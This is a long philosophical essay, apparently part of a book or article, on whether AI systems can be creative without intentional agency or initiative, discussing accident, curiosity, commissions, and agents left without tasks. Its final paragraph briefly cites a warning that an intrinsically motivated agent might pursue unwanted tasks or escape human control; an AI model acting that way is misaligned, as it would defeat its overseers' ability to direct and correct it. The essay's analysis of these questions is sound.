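Langland-Hassan uses the songwriters to describe a process between accident and intention. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, and this is no accident even if you didn't intend it. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way, by adjusting millions of connections. Young's genes and experience have tuned him to write the songs he writes. A good result can therefore come from how a system is organised, without being accidental or intended by the system.

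This explains well why the spilled paint doesn't count, but it also includes things that aren't creative, such as a tuned guitar or a calculator, whose correct answers are no accident. Pearson and colleagues add that a single good result doesn't prove that a system is well tuned, and that a well-tuned system might keep making nearly the same thing forever. They also think Langland-Hassan dismisses the link between creativity and praise too quickly.

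Like Boden, they treat creativity as an ability. To have creative ability, a system must be organised so that it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Intentions matter because they are evidence of this ability. If an architect says that she will design a library that stays cool without air conditioning, and then does so, we have good reason to think that she could do something similar again. We would be less sure if she had arrived at the design without aiming at it. But other evidence can be just as good. Pearson and colleagues mention:

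- repeated success
- results that are neither routine nor random
- an explanation of why the work is as it is
- the knowledge that someone designed the system to create things
- the ability to adapt when something goes wrong

Some writers argue that a creator need not be an intentional agent. If a sealed black box kept producing masterpieces, they say, we would call it creative even if it could tell us nothing about its intentions.

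People who create only one great work do not refute this account. Emily Brontë published a single novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but writing it took many smaller creative steps, careful planning and solving problems. We can conclude that she could have written another good novel if she had lived longer. The engineer who makes a fan silent by accidentally dropping it gets nearly full marks on Simonton's formula, but the account sensibly does not count this as creative, because dropping fans is not a way of producing one good invention after another.

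The AI results in mathematics provide only some of this evidence. OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the unit distance problem, which is a good check against a fluke. But solving one problem repeatedly doesn't show that a model can come up with different new ideas. For that we would want several original results from the same system. The Jacobian counterexample doesn't count as a second one, because it involved another company's model.

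Pearson and colleagues require that creative ability be goal-directed, yet they describe evolution as blind and say people are right to call it creative. They could drop the requirement, but then they would need another way to distinguish an ability from a long run of luck. They also say that outputs vary partly because human input continually changes the parameters of many generative systems, but in most released models the parameters stay fixed.

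Other philosophers think that being creative takes more than the ability to create. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that someone may be able to learn Swahili without ever trying to. But we would not call people creative if they had many chances to create something and never took one. On this view, creativity is a disposition, so a creative person must tend to use the ability. A language model produces something whenever a user asks, but that isn't enough if creativity also requires being able to start without being asked.

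A committed defender of the condition will reject the black box example, just as Paul and Stokes deny that their instinctive toolmakers are creative. But creative ability explains why accidents don't count and why we care about intentions, without making intentions necessary, so the argument from accidents has little force. The argument from praise is stronger, because Pearson and colleagues answer it by treating the praise we give machines as mere approval, and someone who thinks that calling something creative must involve giving it credit will not accept that answer.

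### Agency without consciousness

AI systems might also meet the intentional agency condition, most directly by being conscious. Langland-Hassan asks how we know that they are not, but Pearson and colleagues say that nobody has yet defended this answer at length. A more common argument is that an agent does not have to be conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if that helps us predict what it will do. For example, we can plan our moves against a chess program by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. We use much the same method with other people, since we can't observe their mental states directly either.

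Leonard Dung and Dan Ventura, among others, argue that an agent needs goals but not consciousness. In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) observe that creative programs generally cannot explain why they create without referring to their designers' goals and values. They propose a minimal model of intentional agency that is not based on human beings, and expect that a program would seem more creative if it could give its own reasons for creating.

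The trouble with this approach is that even very simple things have goals. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a houseplant turns its leaves to get more light. If that is enough for agency, meeting the agency condition means very little, so a stricter condition would have to specify what else is needed. A reasonable requirement would be the ability to pursue a goal by many different routes and give up the ones that fail, which AI agents can do and a thermostat can't. But someone who follows Wolf would still say that an AI agent doesn't appreciate what it is doing.

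Tom McClelland (2026) describes a "dialectical stalemate" over whether agency requires consciousness. A sceptic says that creativity requires agency and that agency requires consciousness. A defender of AI creativity can reply that agency doesn't require consciousness. McClelland notes that the defender gives up nothing by saying so, but the sceptic can just as easily insist on the opposite. No experiment on the AI system would end the stalemate, because the two sides could agree on everything the system does and still use "agency" differently.

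*On the Creativity of AI Agents* argues that agents built on language models are creative when judged by the observable features of their outputs, though not at the most sophisticated level. They still lack key aspects of creativity, it argues, when judged by the underlying process and its personal and social side. This describes the situation fairly but leaves open which of the two standards we should use to define "creative".

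Whether a creator must be an intentional agent may depend on why we want to know. A university looking for help with unsolved problems needs a system with creative ability, whether or not the system is conscious. But for a reader who wants to know whether a poem expresses someone's grief, it matters a great deal whether its author can feel grief. The intentional agency condition is most convincing in cases like the poem. It is a much weaker reason to deny that a model was creative when it found a new proof, though one might still deny that the model deserves praise for it.

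### What people call creative

Much of this argument relies on claims about how people use the word "creative". Paul and Stokes say that calling a sunset creative sounds like nonsense. Pearson and colleagues reply that people are now quite comfortable calling AI creative. To support this, they counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of digitised books and in a large collection of online news. They report that use of "creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017 and also rose recently in the news.

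These counts are weak evidence. As Pearson and colleagues acknowledge, a search for "creative AI" also finds sentences that deny it exists. The phrase is also often just a label. A company that sells "creative AI tools" may mean only that designers use them, as with "creative software". People also wrote far more about AI in these years, so phrases such as "medical AI" probably became more common too. The comparison with musicians, painters and engineers doesn't correct for this. It would be better to take a random sample of sentences about AI and have readers count how many call it creative.

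The dates are a problem as well. The book search was set to average each year with the three years on either side, so a rise that began in 2020 would already show up in 2017. Both counts stop in 2022, although Pearson and colleagues did the searches in March 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the counts leave out nearly everything people have written about it.

Pearson and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents significantly lower than humans for both agency and creativity. People who gave higher ratings for one also tended to give higher ratings for the other. We would expect this if people infer creativity from agency, as the intentional agency condition suggests, but they might instead infer agency from creativity, or a low opinion of machines might lower both ratings. In experiments with labels, people also gave lower ratings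 to paintings labelled as AI-made, but we can't tell from this whether they did so because they thought intention was missing.

Some people may call AI creative because they wrongly imagine that it has a mind, as some sceptics suggest. But a 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, which Pearson and colleagues also cite, found that most people in the United States do not believe that AI is conscious. Philosophers such as Langland-Hassan and Helliwell are prepared to call AI creative without assuming that it is conscious or has intentions. Their usage counts for more than a headline's because they have thought about the question carefully, though they, like their opponents, have a theory to defend.

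Even good evidence about how people use the word "creative" would not by itself settle whether creativity requires intention, just as people's saying that the sun rises doesn't show that the sun moves around the Earth. But the claim that the word itself implies an intention is a claim about how competent speakers use it, and it looks doubtful if many of them use the word differently.

An experiment could test this more directly. Participants would all read about the same new and useful invention by a machine. One group would learn that the machine regularly produces such inventions and has goals of its own, another that it regularly produces them but has no goals, and a third that this invention was a fluke. If only the fluke lowered the creativity ratings, that would support Pearson and colleagues. If the lack of goals also lowered them, that would support Paul and Stokes more strongly than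 the sentence about *Guernica* does.

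## Whether the creator must take the initiative and not just carry out instructions

In January 1937 representatives of the Spanish Republic asked Pablo Picasso for a large mural for their pavilion at the Paris world's fair. He accepted, but he had not settled on a subject when German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica on 26 April. He began sketching *Guernica* five days later. The mural was somebody else's idea, but Picasso decided what it would be about. Hardly anyone thinks the commission makes the painting less creative.

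AI systems usually work on request too, and some critics say this is why they are not creative. In their view, a creator has to take the initiative, and a system that waits for a prompt only carries out someone else's aim. Taking the initiative is different from having intentions, which the intentional agency condition requires. A bricklayer who builds a wall exactly as the foreman described lays every brick intentionally, but the wall wasn't his idea. If a timer starts a program at six every morning, the program writes its poem without waiting for a request, but nobody would conclude that it has intentions. So even if we could prove that a model has intentions, that would not show that it takes the initiative.

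### Four parts of initiative

Several people can share the initiative in one project, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

- Who starts the work?
- Who chooses the problem?
- Who sets the standard of success?
- Who decides to stop?

The Spanish Republic commissioned *Guernica* for the 1937 Paris world's fair, but Picasso chose its subject, judged his sketches by his own taste and decided, within the fair's deadline, when the canvas was finished.

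The poem at six in the morning suggests that starting the work matters little on its own. Who sets the standard depends a good deal on the field. A proof has to be correct, and neither the mathematician nor the person who posed the problem can relax that standard, but a painter can decide that a crooked table looks better. Stopping can mean finishing or giving up. Brainard cites Monroe Beardsley's view that the creative process starts when an artist suspects they have found something promising and lasts until they judge the work complete.

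### Why initiative might be necessary

Brainard reports an argument by the philosopher Elena Popa that AI systems ultimately rely on human goals and values. They can pursue a goal but can't set one. For example, Brainard can decide to earn a purple belt in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, but ChatGPT can't. This is only partly because it lacks a body, since it also can't freely decide to write a sonnet about cheese, although it starts at once when someone asks.

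The poet and programmer Allison Parrish, whom Brainard also quotes, writes code that produces poems. She thinks it is always a mistake to attribute volition to the computer instead of its programmers. She publishes her books under her name alone, just as Jackson Pollock did not share credit for his paintings with a paint can. Her view is convincing for her own programs, which she writes because she wants a certain kind of poem. It fits a chatbot less well, since the developers never wanted a poem about cheese and may never learn that their system wrote one. If anyone's will lies behind that poem, it is the user's, though a user can want a poem without thinking of its best lines.

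Psychologists distinguish between solving a problem and finding one, which gives them a version of the objection that doesn't depend on free will. Mark Runco argues that creative work often involves problem finding and intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work itself, and he thinks AI lacks both. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* quotes Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

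The best-known evidence comes from a study of art students in Chicago that Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi began in the 1960s. They asked 31 students to choose from 27 objects, arrange their selection and draw it. The students who handled more objects and examined them more closely tended to make drawings that judges rated as more original. These students also tended to be doing better as artists seven years later. But the researchers had asked for the drawing and supplied the objects, so the students chose their artistic problems within somebody else's assignment. The study suggests that choosing the problem matters for creativity, but it provides no evidence that initiating the work does.

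### Curiosity

Brainard adds her own requirement, curiosity. She believes that a creator always learns something, and she argues that wanting to learn it must be part of the creator's motivation. The novelist Zadie Smith, for example, said that all she can do when she develops a plot is follow her curiosity. Brainard accepts that a model has preferences in one sense, because the people who built it and wrote its training data have shaped what it does. But she denies that these preferences matter to the model, which in her view can learn something without caring whether it does.

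She also discusses the philosopher Lani Watson's principle that people generally aren't curious about something if they turn down free information about it. If a student tells his professor that he is curious about a point in the lecture, then leaves when she offers to explain it, although he has nowhere else to be, he probably wasn't very curious. AI agents often pass this test, since they read search results that bear on their task. But the principle can only rule curiosity out, since even a thermostat takes in every temperature reading without being curious about the weather.

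Whether anything matters to a model depends on its inner life, so this debate reaches the same stalemate as those over agency and consciousness. But Brainard also says that a model "will not pursue anything" unless told to, and researchers can test that claim about behaviour by leaving a model without a task.

### What the ignorance principle excludes

Gaut's ignorance principle might seem to support the objection about initiative. Under this principle, if you are creative in making something, you can't have known in advance both exactly what you were aiming at and exactly how to achieve it. This rules out creativity for the first of Brainard's two carpenters, who copied her dollhouse from a plan in a library book, but not for the second, who experimented.

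When Brainard returns to the carpenters to explain curiosity, she adds that the first one is working on commission and isn't particularly interested in the job. The carpenters now differ in three ways, so we should change one at a time. Suppose a customer asks the second carpenter for a dollhouse by Christmas, in any style she likes. She experiments as before, and the result is just as creative. Now suppose the first carpenter builds from the library book for her own pleasure, with no customer. She has taken the initiative, but she still follows every step of someone else's design. So the principle excludes following an exact plan, not accepting a request.

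The word "both" in the principle matters for mathematics. A mathematician can know exactly what she wants, such as a proof of a particular statement, and still be creative, as long as she doesn't know how to get there. If someone asks her to prove or disprove the statement, she also doesn't know which of the two she will end up doing.

Prompts also vary in how much they fix in advance. If you ask a model to retype a poem in capitals, you have fixed the end and the means. If you ask for a sonnet about cheese, you have fixed the subject and the form but none of the lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut objects to exact plans because with one you know the outcome in advance. Someone might say that a neural network always follows an exact plan because it performs a fixed calculation, but nobody knows the sonnet before the model has written it.

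### Prizes, rivalry and fear

The evidence that creativity needs intrinsic motivation is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1973 study in which children made less creative drawings when offered a prize. After many similar results, Teresa Amabile concluded that external rewards hamper creativity. She later qualified this, because rewards helped when researchers first encouraged people to think about what they enjoyed in the activity. In a 2001 study, psychology students came up with more creative titles for short stories when offered money, even without this encouragement.

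Gaut also mentions cases from history. Paul MacCready said he took up the problem of human-powered flight, which he solved in 1977, to pay off his debts with the prize money. James Watson and Francis Crick wanted to beat Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA, and rivalry spurred on Picasso and Matisse. One historian argues that Polish codebreakers beat the French to the German Enigma code because they were more afraid of an invasion. Gaut contrasts creativity with generosity, since someone who gives to charity only to look good isn't being generous, but someone who makes gorgeous art only for fame is still being creative. The philosopher Matthew Kieran replies that only "exemplary" creativity requires intrinsic motivation, which concedes that other creativity doesn't.

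These cases refute the claim that creators must work for the love of it. But they don't show that creators can do without initiative, because nobody ordered MacCready to build an aircraft. He heard about a prize and decided to go after it. Critics of AI can therefore drop the requirement of intrinsic motivation and say that a creator needs some motive of its own, even if it is only a desire for money.

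The codebreakers are a problem for Brainard, though. They wanted to know how Enigma worked, but perhaps only because they were afraid. If wanting to know for that reason counts as curiosity, so does wanting information for any other purpose, and an AI agent that looks for the cause of a bug to fix a program comes close to being curious. If the codebreakers' motive doesn't count, Brainard would have to say they weren't creative. She could reply that they must also have found the puzzle interesting. Perhaps they did, but we shouldn't need to know that before we call their work creative.

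### What a commissioned painter is free to do

Critics can also say that a commissioned painter has freedoms that a prompted model lacks, such as the freedom to refuse. In 1958 Mark Rothko agreed to paint murals for an expensive restaurant in New York. After eating there, he withdrew and returned the money. Chatbots refuse some requests too, such as requests for help building a weapon. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* objects that an agent can't refuse to generate a response. But a refusal is a response, so this means only that the agent can't stay silent. A better objection is that chatbots turn down certain requests because developers trained them to, whereas Rothko withdrew because he came to hate the thought of his paintings in that room.

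Even so, creativity doesn't require the freedom to refuse. David Drake was an enslaved potter in nineteenth-century South Carolina. His owners could force him to make storage jars, and he wrote his own short poems in the wet clay of some of them. It would be absurd to call him uncreative because he couldn't refuse the work, though he did add something that nobody had ordered.

A painter can also reinterpret a request. In 1573 Paolo Veronese painted a Last Supper for a convent in Venice, and the Inquisition objected to its buffoons, drunkards and German soldiers. When it ordered him to correct the picture, he responded by renaming it *The Feast in the House of Levi*. Models often have to interpret requests too, because most prompts are vague. Asked for a poem about cheese, a model could write one about a failing marriage in which the couple quarrel over the cheese. Training that rewards the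 answers people prefer may make such departures rarer, but it doesn't make them impossible.

The remaining difference is that many painters care deeply about the result, and we have no good evidence that models do. But a painter who is bored by a client's family may still find a brilliant way of grouping them, just to get the job done. Caring probably makes people more creative because it keeps them working after they have had one adequate idea. If so, caring is a cause of creativity, not part of its definition, and a system that keeps working for some other reason could be creative without caring.

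### Programs built to take the initiative

In 2010 the researcher Kyle Jennings proposed three conditions for creative autonomy. A program must be able to evaluate its work without asking for anyone's opinion, change its standards without being told when or how, and do neither purely at random. Without the third condition, a program that made random choices could qualify. Jennings thought a program would be more likely to become autonomous among many other creators and critics than in isolation, much as a young artist may learn from several teachers without agreeing with any of them.

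Jennings's conditions concern the standard of success, so a portrait painter who works only on commission could meet them all. Current AI agents can evaluate their own work to some extent but are poor at changing their standards. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* points out that an agent's experiences normally do not change the language model inside it.

Simon Colton's art program The Painting Fool could turn down a request. At an exhibition in Paris in 2013, it analysed how positive or negative newspaper articles were and derived a simulated mood from them. The mood affected how it painted visitors' portraits, and if the news was bad enough, it declined to paint one. Colton's team had decided that gloomy news should lead to a refusal, and the refusal had nothing to do with the portrait. Refusals are evidently easy to program, so a refusal alone is little evidence of initiative.

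Other researchers have tried to build a kind of curiosity into AI systems. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent whenever the result of its action differed from what it had predicted. The agent learned to get through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward for playing well, because unfamiliar parts of the level were harder to predict and so brought more reward. A well-known weakness of this method is that an agent may keep watching a television that shows random pictures, since it can never predict the next one. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead, so that the agent would earn nothing for watching random pictures, which it can't get better at predicting.

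Such an agent chooses what to explore, although its designers chose what it finds rewarding. That doesn't disqualify it, because people didn't choose to be curious either. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* still calls this an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. Creative people take an interest in a particular task and may even change it to make it more enjoyable.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton use their minimal model to look for goals that don't come from a designer. They start from living things. A bacterium has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone decided so. An artificial agent that had to maintain itself would have its own reason to act, and perhaps to try something new when its old habits stopped working. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself, because its files stay on the disk however badly it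 writes. But an agent that created things for its own survival might make nothing that people would value.

### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, three times each as agents without a task. The agents could save notes and message a human operator. Whenever an agent finished, software restarted it, for ten cycles in all. Seven of the 18 agents, including all those based on GPT-5 and o3, set themselves projects. Four ran experiments on their own behaviour. The other seven, including all three based on Opus, philosophised about their own nature.

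One of the o3 agents began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have copied this in methods for finding short paths. The agent proposed a negative scent to mark bad routes. It wrote out an algorithm, analysed a small example and planned an experiment. It could not run its code, so it went through the code step by step in writing and found four bugs. This is respectable work for an agent without a specific assignment, but the central idea was not historically new. James Montgomery and Marcus Randall had published ant algorithms with an "anti-pheromone" in 2002.

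These results count against Brainard's claim that a model will pursue nothing unless someone tells it to, though less than they seem to. The prompt allowed the agents to do what they wanted, but it also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, so they were following an instruction to find something to do. They also couldn't decide to stop, because the software kept restarting them. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not self-awareness.

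Choosing a good problem is harder than choosing just any problem. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and let it set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs to test for perfect numbers, which are all common exercises in training data. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task, and then set itself the same one again. It explored the files around it only if the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often reread the same ones. Nachkov and colleagues suspect that nobody had trained the model to come up with tasks, and they see no reason why such training shouldn't work.

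A more capable system had a milder form of the same problem. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited it. This led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often correct but "scientifically unremarkable", so Schwartz worked with experts to steer the project towards questions that people in those fields cared about.

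### Who set the 3-SAT problem?

The most striking recent claim of independence concerns 3-SAT, a problem in computer science. Given a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, the problem is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets them all. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so every extra switch doubles the number to try. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with n, though possibly more slowly than 2^n.

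Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The model did not come up with the hypothesis it refuted, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic does not say who gave the model the problem, or whether the model picked it from a list. "No human input" most naturally means that nobody helped once the work had begun, and it may describe only the successful run. People could have made important decisions before that, such as which problems to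 try first and how to word the prompt.

In comparable projects, people chose the target. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He left the mathematical choices to the model, which tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Most of his other messages were encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The project produced a new lower bound, which was less than he had asked for.

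Encouragement can determine when the work stops, even though it adds no mathematics. Without Sumner's second request, the project would have ended after 650 failures. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI also told its model GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up, and that the model then proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks.

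People sometimes keep even more of the initiative. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts that Anthropic researchers gave a Claude model when looking for weaknesses in cryptographic methods. In one, the researchers complain that models don't try because they think the problem is impossible. In another, the researchers write "we don't want to change the targets" and demand a publishable result. They chose the problem, set the standard and wouldn't let the model give up.

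If the work on 3-SAT began in a similar way, Anthropic's staff chose the problem and started the work. That would affect who deserves credit for the choice, but it wouldn't make the algorithm any less creative. The ignorance principle doesn't exclude the algorithm either, because nobody knew how to build one, or even whether one existed.

### A sonnet, a portrait and an open brief

Some prompts let the agent choose the problem. TheoremDB, a public workspace for machine mathematics, offers one that tells an agent to choose a promising open problem from the site's directory, look at earlier attempts and pursue one approach in depth. The agent should continue until it has resolved the problem, needs the user's help or has nothing useful left to do. We can compare this with a chatbot's sonnet written on request and a painter's commissioned portrait.

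| | Prompted sonnet | Commissioned portrait | Research agent with an open brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The user | The client, if the painter accepts | The user |
| Who chooses the problem? | The user chooses the subject and form, the model the approach | The client chooses the sitter, the painter the pose and style | The agent, from a directory that people provide |
| Who sets the standard of success? | The developers through training, and the user | The painter and the client | Mathematics decides what is correct, and the prompt what is worth trying |
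| Who decides to stop? | The model ends the poem, but the user can ask for another | The painter, within the client's deadline | The agent, under conditions in the prompt |

Initiative comes in degrees, but the three cases don't form a simple ranking. The research agent has more choice of problem than the portrait painter, who has to paint whoever sits down, but the painter has more say over what counts as success. Adding up the answers into a single score would hide this difference.

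An agent also continues to choose problems after the work has begun. In a long project, it has to decide which special case to try first, which approach to drop and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. OpenAI's model made many decisions like these when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, although Erdős had posed the problem. An agent that works for days on a single request can therefore show more initiative than a chatbot that picks its own subject for a limerick.

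None of this gives us a good reason to require initiative before we call a particular poem or proof creative. Many good works began with someone else's request. Requiring some initiative of a creative person is more reasonable, at least if creativity is a disposition and not just an ability. Suppose a woman writes a brilliant poem whenever a friend asks for one, but never writes or even thinks of writing otherwise. Her poems are creative, but we might hesitate to call her creative, and most chatbots are in the same position because they write only when asked.

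AI systems wait for requests partly because developers train them to do what users ask. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* warns that an agent with authentic intrinsic motivation might prefer tasks that are useless or far from what people want, and might even escape human control. Companies therefore have a good reason to build systems that wait, and a system that waits may still be able to choose a worthwhile problem for itself.
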